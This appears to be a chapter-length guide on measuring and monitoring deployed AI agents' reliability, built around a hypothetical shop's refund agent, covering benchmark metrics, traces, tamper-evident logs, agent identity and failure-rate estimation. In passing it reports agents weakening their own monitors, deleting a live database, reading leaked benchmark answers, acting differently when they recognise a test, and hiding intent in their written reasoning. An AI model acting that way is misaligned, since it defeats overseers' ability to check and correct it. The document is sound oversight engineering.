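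Two measures of trajectory consistency compare the agent's actions from run to run. One is based on how often the agent uses each type of action, and the other on the order of the actions. The order score is calculated by dividing the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other by the length of the longer sequence, then subtracting the result from 1. If the refund agent reads the policy, looks up the order, pays the refund and writes to the customer on one run, and swaps the first two steps on the next, it scores 1 for its choice of actions and 0.5 for their order. This swap is harmless, but it would matter a great deal if the agent sometimes paid before reading the policy.

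Resource consistency covers cost, time and the number of calls. The calculation divides each resource's standard deviation by its mean, averages these ratios, and raises e to the negative of that average. If five runs of a case cost 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12 cents, the mean and standard deviation are both 4 cents, so the ratio is 1 and the score on cost alone is e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

Consistency was a weak point for all 15 models. Averaged over the two benchmarks, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, even though a temperature of zero removes one of the main sources of variation. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but often performed them in a different order. On GAIA, cost and effort also varied widely, and became less predictable as the questions got harder. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model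 can vary more because it has more ways to solve a problem.

An agent can also score high on outcome consistency because it reliably fails. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest average accuracy of the 15, at 16.7%, but the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83. These numbers fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks rather than the five in the protocol, because 62 successes in 78 runs is 79.5%, and no number of successes in 130 runs rounds to that. If there were three runs, GPT-5.5 got the same result every time on 21 tasks but succeeded every time on only 18 or 19, about 70%.

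### Robustness

Each of the three robustness measures is a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions, up to a maximum of 1

If the refund agent decides 80% of cases correctly in the standard test and 72% when customers write with typos, its prompt robustness is 72/80, or 0.9. Fault robustness and environment robustness use the same ratio, with broken tools and altered formats, respectively, in place of typos.

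Most models did well with both faults and new formats. But the fault test is easier than a 20% fault rate would be, because in the published pseudocode the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would see no faults in about four tasks out of five. Truncated, garbled or empty responses, which an agent could easily mistake for real data, make up only a tenth of the faults. The shop would learn more by making its own test harder, for example by having the payment service process a refund but time out before confirming it.

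The format changes have a similar limit, because they all preserve the meaning of the data. They would not cover the payment service that starts reading amounts in dollars instead of cents.

The models differed more clearly in how they handled paraphrased prompts. On GAIA, prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on GAIA it can lead the agent to run a different web search. The refund agent also has few tools, which is encouraging, but its policy questions are more open. A customer who writes "came a bit worn" may not mean the same as one who writes "damaged".

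Robustness is a ratio, so a poor agent can score well on it. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a robustness of 0.98 and an accuracy of 20.5%.

### Predictability

An agent is predictable if its confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. A shop could use that confidence to send doubtful cases to an employee.

Calibration compares stated confidence with actual success. The calculation groups tasks by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and subtracts the weighted average gap from 1. If the agent is right in 80% of the cases where it claims 80% confidence, there is no gap. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score combines the two:

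Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure

Suppose the refund agent is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every case. Its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5 because identical ratings can't help pick out bad decisions. Its Brier score is still 0.84. Now suppose it reports 95% whenever it is right and 30% whenever it is wrong. Calibration drops to 0.90, but the Brier score rises to 0.98, and the shop could catch every mistake by checking the cases rated 30%.

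Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it has worsened in some of the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents on τ-bench were no more accurate when they skipped the tasks they were least sure of than when they skipped tasks at random.

The overall predictability score is the Brier score, which can be high even when an agent's confidence ratings barely separate its successes from its failures. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on τ-bench, but an agent with the same accuracy that reported 79.5% confidence every time would score 0.837. By the same calculation, a constant rating would have given GPT-5.2 a score of 0.76. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 0.69, so its actual ratings did worse than a constant one. An operator who wants to route cases by confidence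 should also check the discrimination score, which measures this separation directly.

Asking an agent to grade itself is crude, but Rabanser and colleagues chose it because users of commercial models generally can't see the models' internal probabilities, and because having a second model check the work adds cost and delay. The shop could afford a second model for its larger refunds.

### Safety and the overall score

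Here safety means only that failures do limited damage. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. Harm severity covers only the tasks that do have one, and uses the worst violation in each, with a weight of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity. The harm score is 1 minus the average weight. Together they give

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

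Suppose 2% of the refund agent's tasks contain a violation, and the average severity is 0.5. Safety is then 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. That score is high, but at 1,000 requests a day, the agent would still commit 20 violations daily. The score would be practically the same whether all 20 were of medium severity or about 13 were minor and seven were of maximum severity.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. They treat safety as a hard limit instead. If the refund agent scored 0.80 on each of the other three, including a safety score of 0.99 would raise its average to 0.85, even though it commits 20 violations a day. A safety score of 0.99 is just as misleading when reported separately, so the shop should look at the number of violations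 at each level of severity.

It should also set those severity levels itself. In the published method, GPT-4o rates severity from 0 to 10 and is instructed to rate the exposure of personal data 6 to 8. Ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 count as medium. An agent that emailed a customer's home address to a stranger would probably get a weight of 0.5, the same as a much less serious mistake.

Here are three of the 15 models on the 26 verified τ-bench tasks, with figures from Princeton's dashboard.

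| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
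| Tasks without a violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Newer models broke the rules far less often than the oldest ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-5.5 still committed a violation in about 6% of its runs, which is too high for a refund agent to be released. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 differed by only one run, too small a gap to be meaningful. GAIA is less useful for measuring violations because its agents answer questions rather than move money, and nearly all the models scored 0.99 or 1.00 for safety there.

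### Reliability and capability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy have brought only small improvements in overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They say τ-bench's more structured setting could be one reason for this gap, but differences in difficulty or test procedure may also contribute.

Some people would argue that reliability needs to be measured separately only for now. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can report full confidence every time and be right. On this view, if models keep getting more capable, they should become reliable without anyone measuring it.

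Rabanser and colleagues accept this only for a model with 100% accuracy. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below 100%, two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, as versions A and B of the refund agent do. Even at 99% accuracy, the refund agent would get ten requests a day wrong. How the shop can guard against these errors depends heavily on whether they always involve gift returns or could affect any customer's request.

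The reliability measures depend on accuracy more than Rabanser and colleagues suggest when they call them independent of it. If an agent always reports its average accuracy as its confidence, its Brier score rises from 0.84 at 80% accuracy to 0.95 at 95%, even though its confidence never distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. For an agent with the same success rate on every task, the same rise in accuracy raises outcome consistency from 0.36 to 0.81. Some of the improvement in reliability is therefore just improvement in accuracy. A model can also score well on reliability without being very useful. On GAIA, one model answered only 25.7% of the questions correctly but had an overall reliability of 0.82, higher than the 0.79 of GPT-5.5, which answered 62.8% correctly. Operators should always read the overall score alongside accuracy and shouldn't decide a release on it alone.

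### What the results leave open

The experiments use two benchmarks, with only 26 tasks from the one that resembles customer service. Rabanser and colleagues ran each benchmark with a single harness, so another harness might give the same models a different reliability profile. GPT-4o judged safety, and AI judges make mistakes. The agents ran at a temperature of zero, which may make them look more consistent than they would be in products that use a higher temperature.

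The protocol includes no attacks. Its typos and timeouts test how the refund agent copes with ordinary problems, but not how it handles a receipt that contains hidden instructions. The shop has to add attack tests based on its own list of threats.

Rabanser and colleagues also reviewed three public failures, including the Replit coding agent's deletion of a live database, and concluded that their measures could have revealed each weakness before release. This is plausible, but they matched the incidents to the measures afterwards and did not test the agents involved. The evidence would be stronger if the measures had predicted which agents would fail.

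Errors in the test can distort a baseline. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved for nearly every agent. An agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Before blaming the shop's agent for a wrong refund, an employee should check that the expected answer follows the policy.

Agents can also find the answers without doing the work. Princeton's team found three ways agents could get the GAIA answers. The folder with the task files also contained the answer, the file paths included the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers were on public websites. In many cases the agent went straight to one of those copies. The team has closed all three routes, but clues like the benchmark's name can also let a model recognise a test. Models may behave differently when they do, which limits what any baseline can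 show. The shop can make its test harder to recognise by using past requests, with names and addresses replaced, and the same tools and message formats the agent will have in use, but this won't rule the problem out.

### A baseline for the refund agent

Before it runs any tests, the shop has to decide what counts as success. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts it as reliable behavior when an agent notices that it lacks evidence and either declines to act or asks a person. That makes sense for a request about a jacket that arrived "a bit worn". But an agent that passed every request to an employee would then count as perfectly reliable, so the shop also needs to count how many requests the agent passes on.

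Suppose the shop collects 200 past requests, including some that employees found difficult, and connects the agent to a copy of the payment service that moves no money. It tests each request 12 times, with five normal runs, five paraphrases, one run with faults and one with altered formats. That makes 2,400 runs, more than two days' worth of real traffic. Tests on this scale can be slow if run one after another. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which introduced the evaluation software that Rabanser and colleagues used, reports that a single benchmark could take weeks that way. The shop would run many cases at once, and after a small change it might repeat only part of the set.

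The record for the approved version might look like this, with invented figures.

| Measure | Approved version | Minimum for release |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, normal runs | 94% | 92% |
| Requests decided correctly in all five runs | 88% | 85% |
| Requests passed to an employee | 11% | Between 5% and 20% |
| Prompt robustness | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Fault robustness | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Discrimination of confidence ratings | 0.68 | None, because the shop doesn't route cases by confidence |
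| Violations in 1,000 normal runs | 2, both forbidden refunds that the payment service rejected | None that exposes a customer's data or gets past the payment service |

Two violations are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but they show what kind of mistake this version makes. The check on payments stopped both violations.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds two dimensions that address what happens after a mistake, which Rabanser and colleagues' measures don't cover. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and how long that takes. Governability is whether they can audit and constrain the agent's decisions. The shop can test recoverability before release by planting a wrong refund in the copy of the payment service and timing how long an employee takes to find it and get the money back.

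The record should also list the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, requests and judge used in the test. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that results for one configuration may no longer hold once a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, and recommends retesting the affected parts. If the vendor replaces the model, the shop can run the same 200 requests again and compare the results for each one. If an employee raises the refund limit from $100 to $500, the old requests may not be enough, because none of them required the agent to decide on a $400 refund alone.

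## Recording what the agent does

The shop can compare the agent's later behaviour with its baseline only if it keeps comparable records of the agent's real work. It can't count on reconstructing an event afterwards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an account of a workshop that NIST held in May 2026, reports that incidents are hard to reproduce because an agent's behaviour varies between runs.

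### What a trace contains

Like the baseline record, a trace has to identify the agent's model, prompt, tools and permissions. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a program that collects most of this from the agent's configuration files, both on a schedule and whenever someone edits them. It records the model's provider and version, the tools, the other systems the agent depends on, and a hash of the standing instructions. The hash is a short string computed from the instructions, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. The shop could add the permissions, store each combination once under a number, and put that number in every trace.

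Configuration files can't show every change, because a provider can update a model without its customers doing anything. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore have the program regularly query the provider for the version that is running. The shop should also record the version the provider reports with each reply, if any, not just the version requested.

The rest of the trace covers a single run. In this shortened, invented example, a customer wants a refund for a $140 coat with a broken zip.

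| Time | What the trace contains | What the shop couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Configuration 41: model version, prompt hash, tools, $100 limit | Did the approved version do this, or a changed one? |
| Start | Account "refund-agent", run 88213 | Did this agent act, or another agent, or an employee? |
| 10:02:11 | The customer's message and photograph | Did hidden instructions influence the agent? |
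| 10:02:14 | Call: read the order. Result: coat, $140, delivered nine days ago | Did the agent misread the date, or receive a wrong one? |
| 10:02:20 | Call: refund $140. Result: rejected, above the limit | How often does the agent try to exceed its limit? |
| 10:09:47 | An employee opens the photograph and approves $140 | Did a person decide, and on what evidence? |
| 10:09:50 | Call: refund $140. Result: no answer within 30 seconds | Why did the agent try again? |
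| 10:10:20 | Call: refund $140. Result: paid | Did the agent get a confirmation before it wrote to the customer? |
| 10:10:24 | Reply telling the customer that she will receive $140 | What did the customer learn? |
| Afterwards | Payment service's ledger: two refunds of $140 for run 88213 | How much money did the shop actually pay? |

The customer received two refunds, totaling $280, because the payment service had carried out the first approved call but was slow to confirm it. Only the last line suggests more than one refund. The service's check let both payments through because it compares each refund with the price paid and doesn't add up the refunds on an order.

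The shop can catch such cases by attaching the run number to every payment and having a program match payments with traces each night. Two payments for one approval point to a repeated call. A payment with no trace may mean somebody else is using the agent's account. If a trace shows a refund but there is no matching payment, a customer is still waiting for her money.

The rejected call at 10:02 did no harm, but a system that logs only completed actions would not have recorded it. The US guidance of October 2026 on control incidents calls for keeping records of an agent's refused actions, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. That article is an Arabic summary of an analysis sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it "may also apply" to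 those that deploy them.

Besides the approval itself, the entry should record whether the employee opened the photograph and how long she spent on the case. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that people who get too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex. An approval then no longer shows that anyone made a decision. The extra details help the shop tell whether the employee did.

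### Where the evidence comes from

The harness can supply most of that trace, but the payment service keeps the ledger. The October guidance lists four layers to monitor: the model, the harness, the host (the machine the agent runs on) and the network. The security executive writing in TechRadar objects that this list omits identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and access grants a deployed agent uses to act. He would also add the logs kept by the systems it acts on.

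| Layer | What it can show | What it misses | Could the agent alter the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The text that went in and came out, including any written reasoning | Whether a tool did what the model requested | Not the vendor's copy, but the model itself produces much of the content |
| Harness | Tool calls, results and approvals | What the payment service did after the timeout | Yes, if it can write to the place where the harness keeps its logs |
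| Host | Programs that ran and files that changed | Whether a refund was within the policy | Yes, if it has administrator rights on the machine |
| Network | Which addresses the agent contacted, when, and how much data it sent | The content of encrypted traffic | Not if separate equipment keeps the log, but it could hide data in permitted traffic |
| Identity and audit logs of the systems acted on | Which account made which change, such as two refunds | Why the agent made the change | Not unless its account has administrator rights there |

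TechRadar argues for the last row because the receiving system writes its own log, so the agent's account of its actions is only a claim to check against that log. The double refund supports this argument. But according to ExecutiveGov, one complaint at the NIST workshop was that conventional monitoring of networks, machines and identities may not capture prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorized agent actions. For instance, if a customer uses hidden text to get a refund without sending a photograph, the ledger shows an ordinary refund. Only the customer's message and the agent's calls reveal the problem, so the shop needs the harness record as well as the ledger.

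TechRadar also notes that agents have weakened their own monitors. The refund agent has no tool for editing files, so its harness log is fairly safe. A coding agent working on the machine that stores its logs could delete them by accident while clearing disk space. The usual protection is to send each entry immediately to a store that the agent's account can't change.

A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable even if somebody gains access to where it is stored. One way to build one is to include in each entry a hash of the previous entry. Changing "two refunds" to "one refund" then changes that entry's hash, which no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An intruder with full control could recalculate every later hash, so the shop should regularly save the latest hash somewhere else. This method can't correct an entry that was false from the start or supply one that the harness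 never made.

Operators also need to decide what happens when recording stops. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October guidance calls for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, and for checking that monitors and logging work before restarting the agent. The shop could hold refunds whenever the log store stops accepting entries. To check the logging, an employee could send a test request for a forbidden refund and see whether it appears in both the harness log and the payment service's log.

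### Agent identity

An audit log is much less useful if people and programs share an account. Suppose an engineer saves time by letting the refund agent log in to the payment service as Maria, who works in customer service. As FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out, a log may then show that an employee's account accessed a system, but not whether the employee or the agent took the action. The shop couldn't count the agent's refunds, and Maria couldn't prove that she hadn't issued a bad one.

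Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, gives a rule for choosing which account an agent uses in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent that does a job for the business acts under its own identity. An agent that does a task for one person also has its own identity, but each request carries that person's identity too. The agent can then do only what both it and the person are allowed to do, and both names appear in the logs.

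The refund agent works for the business, so by this rule it runs under its own name. But it handles one customer's case at a time, so the shop could also partly apply the other half of the rule by attaching the customer's identity whenever the agent looks up an order. The order system would then block the agent from opening another customer's order.

A name in a log is also weak evidence if anybody can use it. Many services accept an API key, a fixed string that works like a password for programs. NIST says that such a key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that has it can use it. A thief with the refund agent's key would appear in the ledger as the refund agent. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this risk, as does Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a protocol under which a stolen token is useless without a separate secret key. Thakker recommends a proxy, a program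 that attaches the credential to each call so that the agent never sees it. But he warns that one shared credential behind the proxy makes every agent look identical in the logs.

In *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, NIST set out ten tenets for such systems. Biometric Update summarizes what they require together, which for the shop would mean the following:

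- A distinct identity: the agent has its own account at every service it uses, and no person or other agent shares it.
- Traceable delegation: the account leads back to whoever launched the agent, here the head of customer service.
- Minimal, temporary and revocable access: the agent gets permission for one order, the permission expires within minutes, and the shop can withdraw it sooner.
- Human involvement when the stakes rise: an employee decides on a $400 refund.
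- Permission kept separate from the agent's choices: the payment service applies the $100 limit, whatever the agent decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record of actions, which the agent cannot alter.

The tenets depend on one another. A "confused deputy" is a program with legitimate powers that somebody tricks into using them on his behalf, as when a customer talks the refund agent into opening a neighbour's order. Biometric Update reports that stopping this takes traceable delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions in combination. (A deterministic decision gives the same answer to the same request every time.)

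NIST acknowledges that present standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Biometric Update doesn't say which ones, but NIST's August post gives a fair idea of the difficulties. For agents inside a company, NIST names existing standards for identity and access, including OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE, and says that narrow, short-lived credentials are possible today. So the shop can already give its agent a distinct identity and minimal access.

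Delegation through a chain of people and agents is less settled. Transaction Tokens, a specification meant to narrow the permission at each handover, is still in development. Work on binding a consumer's agent to the consumer's identity is at an early stage. NIST says there may be no standards for how often agents should ask people for approval, or for what. If customers start sending their own agents to request refunds, the shop may struggle to tell the agents from people.

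Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said that standards are normally much more mature when his team begins such a project (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members build identity systems, likewise says that the identity infrastructure organizations have put in place falls short of the fine-grained results people expect.

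Identities also need upkeep. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes risks listed by the Kantara Initiative, an industry group. They include accounts that remain after their agents are retired and "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its authorization stays the same. The shop might still have a working payment key from a trial agent it retired in spring. It could prevent this by listing every agent account with its owner and deleting accounts that have none.

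### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can reveal problems that actions alone would not. Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that an agent can keep producing the same outputs while its reasons for them change. The refund agent might approve valid requests for damaged goods because the customers sound upset, not because the policy covers damage. Its decisions would look correct until it refused a calm customer with a torn jacket.

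For high-risk agents, Narayanan and Nagaraj propose collecting at least 500 samples of reasoning before release and comparing later reasoning with them. They tested this only in a simulation of 17 agents, so it remains unproven on deployed agents. Participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted records from the reasoning layer, which ExecutiveGov lists among their technical priorities.

Developers report cases in which a model's written reasoning does not reveal what the model is doing. The shop should therefore use the reasoning only as a lead. If the agent writes that it will split a refund to stay under the limit, an employee should look at the payments. Even if the reasoning looks innocent, she still needs to check the tool calls and the ledger. A vendor may supply only a summary of the reasoning, or none.

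### What the records cost

Full traces can include personal data such as customers' addresses, photographs of their homes, or an illness that someone mentions to explain a late return. Every employee who samples traces can read this data, and so can any outside company whose AI model the shop uses to judge the traces. The shop can reduce the exposure by replacing names and addresses with an order number and giving only a few people access to the original messages. It can't delete the originals immediately, because without them nobody can check a suspected prompt injection.

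Logs can also expose the agent's credentials. NIST lists logs among the places where people leave keys and tokens unprotected. If the harness copies the payment key into every trace, anyone who can read the traces can issue refunds. The software should therefore remove credentials before it writes an entry.

Storage is a smaller problem for this shop. Lebanon24 cites BeyondTrust research in which coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks while working on some 132,000 requests, or roughly ten commands per request. At that rate, the refund agent would make 10,000 tool calls a day. If each entry took 5 kilobytes, a year's entries would fill about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. One 2-megabyte photograph per request would add 730 gigabytes a year. Refund work may need fewer calls than coding, but storing even several times as much data would be affordable.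 Protecting the records and having people read them will probably cost more than storing them.

TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical retention period for logs, but some incidents come to light only after that, and the law may require certain operators to keep logs longer. The shop could keep tool calls and payments for two years and customers' messages for six months, with an exception for cases under investigation. It could then still count double refunds from more than six months ago, but it could no longer search messages that old for hidden instructions.

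If a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor has the trace and the shop has the logs of its own order and payment systems, so each can see only part of what happened. ExecutiveGov reports that resellers and cloud providers may also control technical records, and that workshop participants wanted contracts with audit rights and commitments on evidence. The shop should agree on access to the vendor's records before it signs, including how quickly the vendor must hand over a trace and whether it keeps traces as long as the shop keeps its ledger.

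Records are also split across traces when several agents share the work. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the challenges of monitoring. If the shop adds a second agent to inspect photographs, the refund agent's trace may contain only the words "damage confirmed", while the reason is in the other agent's trace. Both agents should attach the same case number to everything they do, and their systems' clocks have to agree. In the coat example, the two approved refund calls were 30 seconds apart. If the payment service's clock were a minute slow, its log would place both payments before the employee's approval.

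## Estimating how often a deployed agent fails

To estimate a failure rate from traces, the shop has to decide what counts as a failure and what total to divide the failures by, choose which traces its employees will read, and work out how far off the estimate could be. The last step matters most for an agent that seldom fails, because a handful of failures is compatible with a wide range of rates.

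### What to count

The shop mainly counts violations, including forbidden refunds that the payment service rejects. It should list these rejected attempts separately from forbidden refunds that went out. Some bad decisions break no written rule, such as refunding a whole $80 order for one broken mug, so the shop also needs a category for decisions that an experienced employee would reverse. Two employees should label some of the same traces independently. If they keep disagreeing about jackets that arrived "a bit worn", the definition probably needs work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise treats reviewers' disagreement as evidence about the categories.

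An agent's failure rate depends heavily on whether failures are counted per action, per task or per day. Suppose the agent handles 30,000 tasks in a month with 300,000 tool calls, and its only failure is to pay forty small refunds on one order on the same day. It fails in 0.013% of actions, 0.003% of tasks and 3.3% of days. The rate per task is closest to what a customer experiences. The rate per action is useful for setting limits on a tool, and the rate per day shows how often somebody has to clean up.

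Whatever unit it uses, the shop needs to count the total as well as the failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* illustrates this with 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode in California. Dividing each company's count by the miles its cars drove changes how the companies rank. Likewise, the shop can't tell much from twelve bad refunds in a month until it knows how many requests the agent handled.

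### Which traces to read

A simple random sample gives every task the same chance of selection. If employees read 1,000 of the month's 30,000 traces and find four violations, the estimated violation rate is 0.4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.0%, or about one to ten violations a day, using a method whose intervals contain the true rate in at least 95% of samples. Random sampling is unbiased, but *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that its estimates vary a lot when defects are rare.

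The shop could instead read more of the risky tasks. Suppose refunds above $50 make up 10% of tasks, and employees read 500 of those and 500 others. They find ten violations in the first group (2%) and one in the second (0.2%). The raw share, 11 in 1,000, is far too high, because half the sample comes from a tenth of the work. Weighting each group by its share of real tasks corrects this:

estimated rate = (0.10 × 2%) + (0.90 × 0.2%) = 0.38%

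Equivalently, each trace gets a weight equal to its group's share of all tasks divided by that group's share of the sample. Here the weights are 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 and 0.90/0.50 = 1.8. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security study of add-ons for agents, used the same method. Add-ons with bundled scripts were 11.5% of the population and 40% of the sample, so each got a weight of 0.29.

The reweighted estimate is hardly more precise than one from a random sample of the same size, with a standard error of 0.19 percentage points instead of 0.20. The single violation among the ordinary tasks accounts for almost half the estimate, and a second one would have raised it from 0.38% to 0.56%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that a reweighted estimate has a large variance when a few failures carry most of the weight. Still, the shop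 now has eleven violations to learn from instead of about four. Precision improves much more when the risky group contains nearly all the failures.

No group can have a zero chance of selection, because weights can't recover failures from tasks that nobody could have picked.

### When the sample contains no violations

Suppose employees read 3,000 random traces and find nothing wrong. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which so clean a result would have only a 5% chance:

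(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With n = 3,000, the bound is about 0.1%. At 1,000 requests a day, that could still mean one violation a day. One violation in the sample would raise the bound to 0.16%, and two would raise it to 0.21%. To show with the same confidence that the agent breaks a rule less than once a month, the shop would need about 90,000 clean tasks, or all its traffic for three months. For the most severe failures, such as emailing a home address to a stranger, reading samples will never be enough, and the shop has to rely on safeguards that make it hard for the agent to commit them.

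A first review of about a hundred traces helps identify the kinds of failure that exist, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that it can't produce a stable rate for infrequent ones. Even if all hundred traces are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, or 30 failures a day for an agent that produces 1,000 traces a day.

The bound assumes that tasks fail independently, but they often don't. A trick posted on a forum can produce twenty bad refunds in an afternoon, which a random sample from the week before would not reveal. In the self-driving data, the variance of the monthly counts for one company, Pony AI, was about three times what independent events would produce. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* widens the margins of error to allow for this, and an apparent improvement at another company, Waymo, can then no longer be distinguished from no change. If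 the payment service rejects 30 forbidden refunds in a month, the 95% interval is about 19 to 41 assuming independence, but 11 to 49 assuming clustering as strong as Pony AI's.

The shop's baseline has this problem. Its two violations came from 1,000 runs, which consisted of 200 requests run five times each. If both violations occurred on the same request, the evidence is closer to one failure in 200, and the upper bound is about 2.4% instead of 0.6%.

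The bound also holds only if conditions stay the same. If 2,500 of the clean traces come from the old model and 500 from its replacement, the bound for the new model is 0.6%, because only its own 500 traces count. A sample from November doesn't bound the failure rate on January's gift returns either.

Reviewers can also miss violations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known violations to the review queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If the shop's employees catch 80% of the planted violations, the upper bound on the violation rate from 3,000 apparently clean traces rises from 0.10% to about 0.12%.

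The last assumption is that the results don't determine when the shop stops sampling. An employee who keeps reading until she has 3,000 clean traces in a row will eventually get them, even from an agent that fails more often than the bound allows. The shop should therefore fix the sample size first or use a method that permits repeated looks. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for a related quantity, the chance that the next task brings a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The classic estimate of that chance, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tasks. If the shop has seen three kinds once each in 3,000 tasks, the estimate is 0.1%. Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound that remains valid however often someone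 checks it. On records of real coding agents, their bound was tighter than a simple version of Good's method adjusted for repeated looks. Their bound also assumes that the mix of tasks stays fixed.

### Correcting an automated judge

Employees can't read 1,000 traces a day, but an automated judge, an AI model that labels traces as acceptable or not, can. Its labels contain two kinds of error. It misses some violations and flags some sound tasks, so the share it flags is a mixture:

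share flagged = (true rate × share of violations caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of sound tasks flagged)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

true rate = (share flagged − share of sound tasks flagged) ÷ (share of violations caught − share of sound tasks flagged)

Suppose the judge flags 3% of the refund agent's tasks, catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of sound tasks. The true rate is (0.03 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. Over ten days, the numbers look like this:

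| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 103 | 25 | 128 |
| Sound tasks | 197 | 9,675 | 9,872 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The judge catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of sound tasks, but only about a third of its flags are correct because sound tasks far outnumber violations. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect.

The correction depends heavily on the judge's 2% false positive rate. If the judge flags 1.5% of sound tasks, the true rate is 1.9%, and if it flags 2.5%, the true rate is 0.6%. The share of violations it catches matters less here. The estimate would be 1.5% if the judge caught 70% of violations and 1.1% if it caught 90%.

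Both error rates come from tasks that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes the uncertainty in these labels as well as in the judge's results. Suppose the judge has labelled a month's 30,000 tasks and, among the tasks that people labelled, it flagged 20 of the 1,000 sound ones and 80 of the 100 violations. The paper's interval for the true rate then runs from almost zero to about 2.3%. Nearly all of that width comes from having only 1,000 labelled sound tasks. With 10,000, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.9% to 1.8%.

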